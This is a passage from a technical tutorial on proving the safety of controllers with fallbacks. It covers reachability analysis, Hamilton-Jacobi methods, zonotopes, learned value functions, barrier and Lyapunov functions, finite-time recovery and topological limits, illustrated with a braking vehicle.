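| Crashed | – | – | unsafe from the start |

The first round deletes the three states in which braking and holding speed may each cause an immediate crash. It keeps "three cells, fast" because no single step from that state ends in a crash. The second round deletes it because braking may lead to an already deleted state and holding speed certainly does. The third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Without the ice, braking would always move the vehicle the shorter distance, and the algorithm would delete only "one cell, fast".

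The algorithm keeps exactly the states from which safety can be maintained. If it deletes a state in round k, a bad enough disturbance can force a crash from that state within k steps. From every state that remains, some action keeps the system among the remaining states, so the algorithm also yields a policy. In this example, the vehicle must brake at "two cells, slow" but may take either action at "three cells, slow".

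The same algorithm finds the recoverable set of a particular fallback if only that fallback's action is available in each state. A fallback that always brakes gives the same three states as before, while one that brakes only when the vehicle is fast gives only "stopped".

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) treats the computation as a game between the controller and its environment. In its example, wind can force a drone into a building from up to three moves away. A program can solve such a game by working backward from the unsafe states, in time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves. The best current methods handle billions of states, partly because engineers can leave out quantities that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

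### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to delete from. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the list with a function. It starts with a function g(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the vehicle, g can be the gap d. The value V(x, τ) is the lowest value g reaches during the next τ seconds, starting from x, if the controller keeps it as high as possible while the disturbance pushes it as low as possible. If V(x, τ) ≤ 0, the controller cannot guarantee that the system will stay safe for those τ seconds.

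In time steps of length Δ, the value follows a recursion that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use directly:

V(x, 0) = g(x)  and  V(x, τ + Δ) = min( g(x), max over u of min over w of V(F(x, u, w), τ) ).

The second equation is the deletion rule with numbers in place of yes and no. As Δ shrinks, it becomes a differential equation known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

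max( ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g ) = 0,  where H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

Here f is the state's rate of change and ∇V contains the slope of V along each axis, so H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves when both sides choose optimally.

If τ is long enough for the vehicle to stop, V = d − v²/10. At 50 m and 20 m/s this is 10 m, the gap that remains after braking. To check this V against the equation, we first compute its slopes, which are 1 along d and −v/5 along v. The gap changes at rate −v and the speed at rate a, so ∇V · f = −v − av/5. The hardest available braking, a = −5, maximizes this and gives H = 0. V also doesn't change with τ, so the first term is zero, and V − g = −v²/10 is never positive. The calculation therefore gives both the boundary, V = 0, and the policy the vehicle needs there, which is to brake at a = −5.

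If the horizon is too short, some states look safe even though safety can no longer be kept. At 39 m and 20 m/s, the value over two seconds is 39 − 40 + 10 = 9 m, but over four seconds it is −1 m. With the speed capped at 14 m/s, a horizon of 2.8 s is enough. Without a cap, no finite horizon is long enough for every state. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the continuous version of the deletion algorithm usually fails to finish for similar reasons.

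Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, point out two choices that are easy to get wrong. The first is between a backward reachable set, which contains the states that can end up in the target at exactly time τ, and a backward reachable tube, which contains those that can enter it at any moment up to τ. Safety requires the tube, because the 60-second set would omit the starting state of two aircraft that pass too close after 30 seconds and have separated again after 60. The second is whether the controller or the disturbance maximises V. If the target is somewhere the controller wants to go, such as the safer set, the controller minimises V and the disturbance maximises it.

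### The cost of dimension

The standard solvers store V on a grid with one axis for each state variable. At 100 points per axis and four bytes per value, the memory required grows as follows.

| Quantities in the state | Cells | Memory for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |
| 13 | 10²⁶ | 400 trillion TB |

A common model of a four-rotor drone uses 13 variables to describe position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. Greater accuracy also requires more computation. Halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64 and doubles the number of time steps, because the solver must shorten its steps in proportion.

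Faster hardware has made it practical to compute these sets during operation for some low-dimensional problems. The computations used to take minutes or hours, so engineers ran them once, before deployment. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a three-dimensional aircraft pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis but 220 milliseconds with 51, which is too slow for a robot that recomputes the set 30 times a second. They write that they "only move the constants" and that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

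Choosing better coordinates can reduce computing time more than using a faster chip. Describing two aircraft at the same altitude takes six quantities, two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. Whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, so three quantities are enough, which reduces the grid from 10¹² cells to 10⁶. Bansal and colleagues review more general ways to split a system into small parts, but these work only if the dynamics have a suitable structure.

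### Which way an approximation may err

When an exact answer is impractical to compute, an approximation can still support a proof if it errs in the right direction, which depends on the purpose. If a team overestimates the vehicle's braking at 6 m/s², it will compute a recoverable set of d ≥ v²/12 and let the vehicle come within 34 m of the wall at 20 m/s. The vehicle will then hit the wall at nearly 8 m/s, even with the fallback braking. If the team assumes 4 m/s², the fallback takes over at 50 m instead of 40 m, which reduces performance somewhat but not safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for Simplex systems in general.

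| Purpose | Set to compute | Acceptable error |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when the fallback must act | Recoverable states | Too small |
| The same, from the other side | Lost states | Too large |
| Show that the fallback avoids the wall from a given start | States it might pass through | Too large |
| Show that no fallback could meet the specification | States lost under every policy | Too small |

Engineers should not stop the deletion algorithm early, because it shrinks the set from outside and an unfinished run leaves lost states in. Growing the set from inside avoids this problem. This method starts with states that are obviously safe forever, such as a parked vehicle, and adds states from which the fallback safely reaches the set. For the braking vehicle, one second of braking adds the recoverable states up to 5 m/s, and two seconds adds those up to 10 m/s. An engineer can stop at any point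 and still have a valid, if small, set. The same idea can also be used to check recoverability during operation.

An ordinary grid solution converges to the true value as the grid gets finer, but on any given grid it may be too high in some places and too low in others. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, because rounding alone can change whether a state there is classified as safe. On their four-dimensional problems, their solver and an established one differed by about 0.35 in values that spanned about 2.6. A proof would have to bound such errors or leave a margin for them.

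### Polytopes and zonotopes

Another way to save effort is to look for a simple invariant set inside the recoverable set, usually around an equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest. A polytope, a region with flat faces, is a common choice. For the vehicle, with speeds up to 14 m/s, one such region is d ≥ cv. Under braking, d falls at rate v and cv falls at rate 5c, so the vehicle stays in the region only if 5c is at least v at every allowed speed. The smallest such c is 2.8, which requires 39.2 m at top speed, twice the 19.6 m actually needed.

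The flatter region d ≥ 1.4v also lies inside the recoverable set, but it is not invariant, because a vehicle braking from 14 m/s on its boundary leaves it. Adding faces reduces the required distance. The conditions d ≥ 1.4v and d ≥ 2.8v − 9.8 together form an invariant polytope that requires 29.4 m at top speed. With n such faces, spaced evenly in speed, the required distance at top speed is 19.6 × (1 + 1/n) m, or 21 m for 14 faces.

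Polytopes can need many faces in high dimensions. Ellipsoids take less storage but usually fit the set less closely. A zonotope is a polytope made up of all the points c + λ₁g₁ + ... + λₚgₚ, where c is its centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators and each λ lies between −1 and 1. A six-dimensional zonotope with 20 generators takes 126 numbers to store. If the model is linear, a program can compute where the whole set goes in one step by multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix, then adding generators for the disturbance.

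Zonotopes are convex and symmetric about their centre, but the true set may be neither. Nonlinear systems are also subject to the wrapping effect, which occurs when a program encloses a set in a simple shape at every step and the excess accumulates. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees per step and the program encloses it in an upright square each time, the computed area doubles at every step and is 256 times the true area after one full turn. Jäger and colleagues limit the effect by dividing the states and parameters into small pieces.

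Programs that compute zonotopes use rounded arithmetic and are too complicated to verify. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use such a program to compute a candidate invariant set, then check it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The set must satisfy three conditions: every allowed action respects the actuator limits, the system stays safe throughout each sampling period, and the system is back inside the set when the period ends. The hard part is proving that one zonotope contains another. A fast numerical solver finds a matrix that demonstrates the containment, and the prover only has to check that matrix exactly.

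The two case studies, a point mass and a jet engine, have only two state variables each, and the paper checks the final containment by eye from a plot. For the point mass, the error bound on position grows by about a millionth of a metre each second, but the stated disturbance can shift the position by a tenth of a metre each second. The bound therefore seems to cover only the undisturbed system. The method looks sound, but neither example yet has a complete machine-checked proof that covers disturbances.

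### Learned value functions

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, the best-known method, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at randomly chosen states and times. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs a lot of data when the system has many dimensions and complex constraints. DeepReach also penalises positive and negative errors equally, so the network may well classify states as safe when safety can no longer be kept from them.

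In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) penalise errors in the dangerous direction separately and aim for a value slightly below the true one. They prove that an exact solution of their modified equation never classifies a lost state as safe. A trained network only approximates that solution, and in the six-aircraft-coordinate problem above it still classified 0.06 per cent of lost states as safe, compared with 1.2 per cent for DeepReach. The table gives collision rates with each network used to decide when to override a simple controller, starting from states that a grid computation had confirmed as safe.

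| Problem | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 3 dimensions, trained pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 dimensions, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 dimensions, trained pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

A collision rate of 7.8 per cent is surprisingly high for a network that misclassifies so few states. One likely reason is that the override acts only near the boundary, so the aircraft keep visiting the states where errors are most common. The collision rate also depends on the override's policy, not just on the computed set of safe states. When Givens and colleagues removed the term that stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe, it never classified a state as safe when safety could no longer be kept, but the collision rate rose to 34.8 per cent, about twice the rate with no override. The override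 was then always active, and its actions came from a meaningless value function.

Feng and colleagues report results in up to 80 dimensions. Their 80-dimensional test problem splits into simple parts, so the true answer is known, and the network wrongly predicted success in about 2 per cent of the cases that should fail. In a harder test, a drone with a 13-dimensional state flies through a gate. The network classified only 3.7 per cent of all states as safe, because success is impossible from most random starting states. A statistical test then confirmed nearly all of that region. A competing method based on reinforcement learning classified 68 per cent of states as safe, although its controller failed in every trial.

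"Confirmed" here means that at most 1 per cent of the states in the region lead to a violation, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the test is wrong. Givens and colleagues likewise bound their network's error on 99 per cent of sampled points, but their theorem needs a bound at every point. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) says that such networks are generally not guaranteed to be correct. Covering the remaining 1 per cent requires either verifying the network itself or using it only to suggest a set that another method can check.

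### Undecidability

A guarded controller is a hybrid system, meaning that its state changes smoothly within a mode and can jump when the mode changes. Computer scientists have shown that no algorithm, however much computing power it has, can decide for every hybrid system whether that system ever reaches a given state.

The proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a given machine will halt. Kamireddy (2018), in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis*, describes how researchers built hybrid systems that simulate these machines, even with only linear expressions in their rules. Such a system reaches its "halt" mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would solve the halting problem.

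A time limit doesn't always make reachability decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that it remains undecidable within a single unit of time if variables can both rise and fall at constant rates. The proof fits unlimited computation into that unit by storing the counters as ever smaller numbers. Time-limited reachability becomes decidable if variables can only rise and the rules never compare two of them. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) shows that with random delays, even approximating the probability of reaching a state is undecidable.

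These constructions need unlimited precision, which no physical machine has, and many particular hybrid systems, including the braking vehicle, are easy to analyse. The theorems rule out a general tool that always stops with the exact answer, but a tool can still expand a recoverable set from inside and sometimes stop before finding all of it, because the part already proved recoverable is safe to use.

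## Choosing a measure of progress and proving that the fallback improves it

A separate proof, based on a progress measure, must show that the fallback will bring the vehicle back to the safer set, since the fallback could keep the vehicle off the wall without doing so. It is easy to pick a bad measure. Suppose the vehicle has no speed limiter and the fallback takes over at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, on the edge of its recoverable set.

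| Time (s) | Gap d (m) | Slack d − v²/10 (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Score of "safer" (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −11 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 0 | 15 | −8.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Speed is again a better measure of progress than the gap, which shrinks to zero even though the vehicle is braking correctly. The slack, the gap that will remain after braking, cannot measure progress either, because it stays constant.

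The slack still matters because it determines where the vehicle ends up. The score of "safer" equals the slack minus 1 minus half the speed, so braking raises it by 2.5 m every second until the vehicle stops. In the table the score peaks at −1, so the vehicle stays outside the safer set. In the earlier run from 12 m at 10 m/s, the slack was 2 m and the score reached zero after 1.6 s. A slack of zero is enough to avoid a crash, but the fallback returns the vehicle to the safer set only if the slack is at least 1 m.

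### Ranking functions

For a system with finitely many states, the natural measure is the number of steps left. A ranking function gives every target state the number 0. It gives other states whole numbers such that the fallback's next step always leads to a smaller number, whatever the disturbance does. The smallest possible numbers come from a game against the disturbance:

R(x) = 1 + min over u of max over w of R(F(x, u, w)).

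If the fallback is already fixed, the minimum drops out because there is only one action to consider.

If we lengthen the icy road from the previous section to four cells and make "stopped" the target, a slow vehicle at least two cells from the wall has rank 1, because braking stops it in time even if it slides one cell. A fast vehicle four cells away has rank 2, because braking makes it slow while it is still two or three cells from the wall. A fast vehicle three cells away has no rank because, as before, it may slide on the ice and crash.

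The rank is a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below 0, so a vehicle with rank 2 stops within two steps. It cannot crash on the way, because "crashed" has no rank. Conversely, if the model is finite and the fallback is certain to reach the target from some state, no run from that state can visit the same non-target state twice, because the disturbance could then force the same loop forever. The longest run is therefore finite, and its length is a valid rank. So if a state in a finite model has no valid rank, the fallback is not certain to reach the target from it.

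### Lyapunov functions

When the state varies continuously, a Lyapunov function takes the place of the rank. This is a continuous function V that is zero on the target and positive elsewhere, and that the fallback lowers everywhere outside the target. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, use a step-by-step condition that amounts to

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −Δ(x),

where Δ is continuous and positive outside the target. The condition must hold throughout a closed and bounded region that the system never leaves under the fallback.

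To prove that V approaches zero, let c > 0 be any level and consider the states in the region where V is at least c. This set is closed and bounded, and Δ has a positive minimum ε on it. V therefore drops by at least ε at each step from this set, so it falls below c after finitely many steps. The sequence 1 + 1/k from the first section violates the condition because its drops shrink to zero as V approaches 1, which is outside the target.

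This argument shows that the system gets arbitrarily close to the target, but not that it arrives, because ε may shrink along with c. Engineers can guarantee arrival by choosing a V that is zero at a point well inside the target. Some positive level of V then lies entirely within the target, and the system reaches that level in finite time.

For the braking vehicle, V is the speed, and the decrease is easy to check. If the brakes deliver a deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², the speed falls by at least 0.4 m/s per period, and the vehicle stops from 20 m/s within 5 s. If the disturbances are random, V may fall only on average, and if V is a neural network, someone has to verify the inequality for that network.

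### The barrier inequality

A Lyapunov function V is more restrictive than safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out that it makes every set of the form "V at most c" invariant. If V were speed, a learned controller that had to obey this condition could never accelerate.

A barrier function h is at least zero on one chosen set and negative outside it. The condition on the controller is

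dh/dt ≥ −γh, with γ > 0,

so h may fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary, provided that the slope of h is not zero there. Ames and colleagues describe how later work extended the condition from the boundary to the whole set, which makes it usable for designing controllers. They allow any strictly increasing function that is zero at h = 0 in place of γh.

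The proof for γh takes one line. The rate of change of h multiplied by e^(γt) is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which the inequality makes non-negative, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there. If the inequality also holds outside the set and h starts below zero, the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). The inequality therefore provides both closure and a form of convergence. Ames and colleagues consider the convergence useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a system out of a set it should never leave.

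For the braking vehicle we can take h to be the slack, d − v²/10. Under an acceleration a, its rate of change is −v(1 + a/5), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At 16 m and 10 m/s, h is 6 m. With γ = 1 the vehicle must already brake at 2 m/s², while with γ = 3 it may accelerate at up to 4 m/s², more than the learned controller can command. A larger γ therefore means later and sharper intervention. On the edge of the set, where h = 0, the vehicle must brake at the full 5 m/s² with either value.

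Outside the set, the inequality requires braking at more than 5 m/s². At 39 m and 20 m/s with γ = 3, it requires 5.75 m/s², so a vehicle that can brake at only 5 m/s² does not move back toward the set. A vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² can satisfy the inequality, but h then approaches zero without reaching it, and the vehicle touches the wall at just under 1 cm/s.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, give a simpler example of the same slow approach. An object moves along a line with a wall at 1 m and should stay beyond 3 m, so h = x − 3. Its controller sets the velocity directly. The ordinary control policy steers the object toward a point behind the wall, and a filter changes the policy's command only as much as the barrier inequality requires. If the object starts at 2 m and γ = 3 per second, then h(t) = −e^(−3t). The violation falls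 from 1 m to 0.05 m after one second and 0.0025 m after two, but it never reaches zero, so a learned controller that had to wait for h ≥ 0 would never resume.

These results assume that the controller adjusts its action continuously. A real controller holds each action until its next check, so a proof has to cover the time between checks. If the controller holds the velocity −γh for a decision period of 0.1 s, h becomes (1 − 0.1γ)h at the next check. With γ = 3 this is 0.7h, so the object stays inside the set, but with γ = 15 it is −0.5h, and an object that starts 1 m inside the set ends the period half a metre outside it.

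### Returning by a deadline

Several papers from 2026 change the inequality so that the system returns in finite time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, aim at a level r > 0 inside the set. They require dh/dt ≥ k(r − h), so h approaches r and crosses zero on the way. From h(0) < 0, it does so no later than

(1/k) ln( (r + |h(0)|)/r ).

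Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, use a power of the violation, dh/dt ≥ γ|h|^ρ with ρ between 0 and 1. As the violation shrinks, this requires a faster return than the ordinary inequality. If w = −h is the violation, then w^(1−ρ) falls at a rate of at least γ(1 − ρ), so it reaches zero within

T = |h(0)|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1 − ρ)).

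Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, instead enlarge the set until it contains the current state, then shrink it back to its original size by the deadline. Proving that a controller keeps the system inside the shrinking set therefore also proves that the system reaches the original set by the deadline.

The table applies these rules to the object that starts 1 m outside its set. The last column assumes the object's speed is limited to 2 m/s, with the gain γ or k reduced until the rule stays within that limit.

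| Rule | Starting speed with a gain of 3 | Latest return with a gain of 3 | Latest return at up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier inequality | 3 m/s | never | never |
| Aim 0.5 m inside the set | 4.5 m/s | 0.37 s | 0.82 s |
| Power rule with ρ = ½ | 3 m/s | 0.67 s | 1 s |
| Set that shrinks at a constant rate | 1/T m/s, no gain needed | the chosen deadline T | 0.5 s |

The constant rate is fastest under a speed limit because the object moves at full speed all the way, while the other rules slow it down as it gets closer. The power rule's slope becomes infinite at h = 0, and Li and colleagues warn that this can make the controller chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary.

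*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) prescribes the whole path of h from its starting value to zero and makes the controller follow it exactly. In a simulated cruise-control problem, a car starts too close to the one ahead, with h = −16, and returns to h = 0 at exactly the deadline of 15 time units. The method used about 25 per cent less control effort than a power rule and 65 per cent less than another fixed-time method. But those methods returned the car to safety earlier, and earlier recovery is usually worth some extra effort in a fallback. In the paper's roundabout simulations, the advantage over the power rule was small. With balanced traffic, energy use was 1.87 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.92 for the power rule, and in heavy traffic both methods failed to find a conflict-free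 merging order equally often.

Actuator limits put a lower bound on the deadline. Gadginmath and colleagues define the barrier authority at a state as the fastest rate at which any allowed action can raise h there. For a set that shrinks at a constant rate, the shortest deadline they can guarantee is the initial violation divided by the lowest authority anywhere in the enlarged set. For the object above, this is 1 m divided by 2 m/s, or half a second. If the lowest authority is zero or negative, this method cannot guarantee any deadline. Actuator limits can also make it impossible to keep the system in the original set. For such cases, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) looks for a smaller set inside it.

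Some finite-time proofs assume that the actuators are strong enough. The theorem by Dorsey and colleagues, for example, applies only if an allowed action satisfying all the conditions exists at every moment, which the paper does not prove in general. In one of their simulations, a system with an unknown parameter returned to the set after 0.53 s, within the guaranteed 2.32 s. Under a controller that used a wrong value for the parameter, the system re-entered the set only briefly. Li and colleagues instead derive conditions on k and r that respect the actuator limits, and all ten of their randomly placed robots returned within the required 6 s. Their method covers only systems in which the action directly affects the rate of change of h.

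### Systems that get worse before they get better

Most machines do not allow such direct control, because a motor or brake changes the speed, which in turn changes the position. Gadginmath and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that should balance upright, where h falls as the pendulum's angle from upright or its speed increases. If the pendulum is more than about 45 degrees from upright and moving away, even full motor power cannot raise h at that moment. When it is momentarily still, no action changes h. The lowest authority is therefore never positive, and their formula gives no finite deadline for this h.

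Engineers usually handle this by applying the barrier inequality twice. They define h₂ = dh/dt + γ₁h, which includes the speed, and require dh₂/dt ≥ −γ₂h₂. The resulting controller protects only the states in which both h and h₂ are at least zero. In their second wall example, Moon and colleagues start the object at 5 m, moving toward the wall at 25 m/s. Its position is acceptable, since h = 2, but with γ₁ = 4.5 and γ₂ = 0.5, h₂ is −16. Solving the equation gives

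h(t) = 6e^(−4.5t) − 4e^(−0.5t),

which reaches −2, the position of the wall, after about 0.32 s. The simulation also ends in a collision, although the controller may use unlimited acceleration.

Throughout this run, h₂ rises steadily as −16e^(−0.5t), which looks like progress toward the protected set, even though the object drives into the wall. Any measure that combines position and speed can improve while position worsens, so the proof also has to bound how far the position can worsen on the way.

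Moon and colleagues add a second boundary for this purpose. They rescale the position as s = (x − 3)/2, so that s is 0 at the desired distance and −1 at the wall. When the controller sets the velocity, they require

ds/dt ≥ −γs/(1 + s).

Near s = 0 this behaves like the ordinary barrier inequality, but the required retreat becomes infinitely fast as s approaches −1. When the controller sets the acceleration, the condition is

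d²s/dt² + c·ds/dt + ω²s/(1 + s) ≥ 0,

which describes a damped spring that stiffens without limit near the wall. The proof uses energy. While the object is moving toward the wall, let

E = ½(ds/dt)² + ω²(s − ln(1 + s)).

The condition makes E decrease as the object approaches the wall. E would be infinite at the wall because of the logarithm, so an object that starts with finite energy cannot reach it. Moon and colleagues call this behaviour graceful because the object may breach the first boundary but never the second.

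The required accelerations are far beyond what most machines can produce. Any controller needs at least 312 m/s², about 32 times the acceleration of gravity, to stop an object moving at 25 m/s within 1 m. For an object starting 1 m from the wall, the paper reports peaks of 3,400 m/s² with strong damping and 4,500 m/s² with weak damping. Those figures seem too low. With weak damping, the energy equation implies that the object turns back less than a ten-millionth of a metre from the wall, where its acceleration is more than 100 million m/s². The simulation's time step of a millisecond was probably too long to capture the peak.

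Two boundaries are still useful when actuators are limited, as long as the proof takes the limits into account. For example, the braking vehicle should stop at least 1 m from the wall and must not touch it. At 10 m/s, a vehicle between 10 and 11 m from the wall can no longer stop 1 m short of it but can still avoid hitting it. The engineer can therefore prove that the fallback returns the vehicle to the safer set from 11 m or farther, and that it prevents a collision from between 10 and 11 m.

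### Obstacles and unwanted stopping points

Sometimes no continuous measure of progress can keep decreasing all the way to the target, however strong the actuators are. Suppose a robot can move in any direction and must reach a point on the far side of a round pillar. It heads straight for the goal, and a barrier filter changes its velocity as little as possible to keep it from hitting the pillar. If the pillar is centered on its path, the filter slows the robot to a stop in front of the pillar. The robot then satisfies the barrier inequality forever without reaching the goal.

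With a round pillar, this happens only to a robot on the exact line through the centre. A robot slightly to one side slides around the pillar, but the closer it starts to the line, the longer this takes. For example, consider a pillar of radius 1 m, a goal 3 m from its centre, and a robot whose preferred speed in metres per second equals its remaining distance in metres. If the robot starts at the pillar's surface, starting ten times closer to the line adds about 0.8 s. The time it may need therefore has no upper limit. A wide, flat obstacle is worse because robots from a whole region move toward the same stopping point.

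No continuous policy can remove every unwanted stationary point, where the robot stays at rest away from the goal. Each stationary point has an index. In the plane, a point that attracts the robot from every direction has index +1, while a saddle, which attracts it along one line and repels it along another, has index −1. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, if the policy points inward at all the boundaries, the indices add up to the Euler characteristic of the region, which is 1 − M for a floor with M separate obstacles. The goal contributes +1, so the other stationary points must contribute −M. In the ordinary case where each of these has index +1 or −1, there must be at least M saddles, one for each obstacle.

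A continuous policy must have these extra stationary points, where a progress measure cannot fall, so no smooth measure can fall everywhere except at the goal. Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon established the same count of stationary points around 1990 for the artificial potentials that guide robots around obstacles. In 2020, Philipp Braun and Christopher Kellett raised a related objection to functions meant to certify both safety and arrival when the unsafe region is bounded.

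de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, apply the theorem to safety alone. They prove that if a continuous policy keeps a system inside a closed and bounded set with a smooth boundary and a nonzero Euler characteristic, the system must have a stationary point in the set. An aircraft that cannot hover has no such point in its position, so no continuous policy based on position alone could keep it over a field without holes. A ring-shaped area has Euler characteristic zero, and the aircraft can circle in it indefinitely.

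The same theorem can rule out a policy that pushes the system inward everywhere on the boundary. In a standard simplified model of a vehicle that cannot move sideways, two controls change two quantities directly, and a third quantity changes only when at least one of the others does. Suppose a continuous policy pushed this system inward everywhere on the boundary of a solid ball of states. Subtracting a tiny constant motion in the third quantity would leave the flow pointing inward, so the altered flow would have a stationary point. At that point the original policy would have to change only the third quantity, which the model does not allow. So no continuous policy can push the system inward everywhere on the boundary, even though the vehicle can stay in the ball by standing still. The argument follows Roger Brockett's 1983 condition for bringing a system to rest at a point. Kvalheim and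 Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, extended the condition to more general sets and noted that it can rule out a barrier function before anyone looks for one.

### Conflicting conditions and irreversible states

Requiring both safety and progress can leave no permitted action. If a robot must move toward its goal at 1 m/s or more, but may approach the obstacle in front of it at no more than 0.5 m/s, it cannot satisfy both conditions. Dorsey and colleagues note that this can happen even with unlimited actuators, when both conditions constrain the same direction of motion. Engineers commonly make the progress condition optional, which keeps the robot safe but removes the guarantee that it will reach its goal.

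In other states, the conditions do not conflict, but the system cannot reach the target. For example, no choice of V gives a rank to a vehicle that has no reverse gear and is parked half a metre from the wall. The engineer can make the fallback take over earlier, so that the system never enters such states, or accept a second target such as "parked anywhere without a collision". Earlier intervention reduces performance, while accepting the second target means that someone may have to move the vehicle before the learned controller can resume.

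### Measuring progress in stages

If the vehicle has a reverse gear, it can return to the safer set in two stages. From 3 m at 5 m/s, it brakes and stops half a metre from the wall, then backs up slowly to 1.5 m. Speed alone cannot measure progress in this recovery, because it rises again when the vehicle starts to reverse. Distance from the 1.5 m mark also fails, because it grows after the vehicle passes the mark on its way towards the wall.

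Using a pair of numbers as the measure of progress solves the problem. The first is the number of stages left, and the second is the measure for the current stage, which is speed while braking and distance from the mark while reversing. A pair with fewer stages left is always smaller, and the second number matters only when two pairs have the same number of stages left. The distance can therefore start at any value when the vehicle begins to reverse, because the number of stages has just fallen.

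Gouda describes what a proof of this kind must show. At each stage, the system must reach a condition using only the actions allowed so far, and those actions must not make the condition false again. For the vehicle, the first condition could be "standing still or reversing slowly", so the proof has to show that braking makes this true and that reversing keeps it true.

Splitting the work this way can make a proof easier even when a single measure exists. One of Gouda's examples is a network of computers that rebuilds a damaged tree of connections. The network recovers even if all its actions are available from the start, but Gouda finds it easier to prove three small claims about three stages than one claim about the whole recovery. Staging slows recovery, because the system has to hold back some useful actions until the earlier stages are complete. The system also needs a reliable way to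 tell when a stage is over.

### Measuring progress over several steps

Another remedy is to let V rise temporarily, as long as it is lower by at least ε after every m steps. The engineer then has to prove separately that the states in between are safe, and has to predict m steps ahead, which lets model errors accumulate.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm plans a fixed number of future actions and chooses the plan that minimises the total predicted constraint violation, with a heavily weighted term for the final state. The total for the chosen plan is the progress measure. It already includes violations predicted a few steps ahead, so it need not rise when they occur.

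Minimising the total is not enough to guarantee a return. Suppose the best plan has violations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 m two, three and four steps ahead. At the next check, the same plan has the same violations one step closer, so the total is still 0.7 m. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore require a margin that increases with each step into the future, by 0.005 in one of their examples. With this margin, each violation shrinks by 0.005 m as it comes one step closer, and the total falls to 0.685 m. The plan's final state also needs its own barrier function, whose decrease makes up for the new step added at the end.

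The theorem shows that the system approaches a slightly tightened version of the set in which the original safety filter works, but gives no bound on how long this takes. The method must solve an optimisation problem at every step. For nonlinear systems, checking the barrier function for the final state also requires finding the global solution to a problem that may have many local solutions. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest trying many random starting points, which will probably find the global solution but does not prove that the solution found is global.

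### Switching between continuous policies

A robot can avoid the stopping point in front of the pillar by choosing a side. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat behind an obstacle. The dog's choice has to jump from left to right somewhere, so its policy cannot be continuous. The paper relates this to a theorem by John Milnor, which implies that the states from which a smooth flow converges to a point must form a region without holes.

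A jump in the policy makes it sensitive to measurement errors. If the routes to the left and right are almost equally long, small errors can make the robot switch routes at every check and stay in front of the pillar. To prevent this, the robot can remember its choice and switch only if the other route appears at least 0.5 m shorter. If it measures each route to within 0.1 m, the other route is actually at least 0.3 m shorter whenever it switches.

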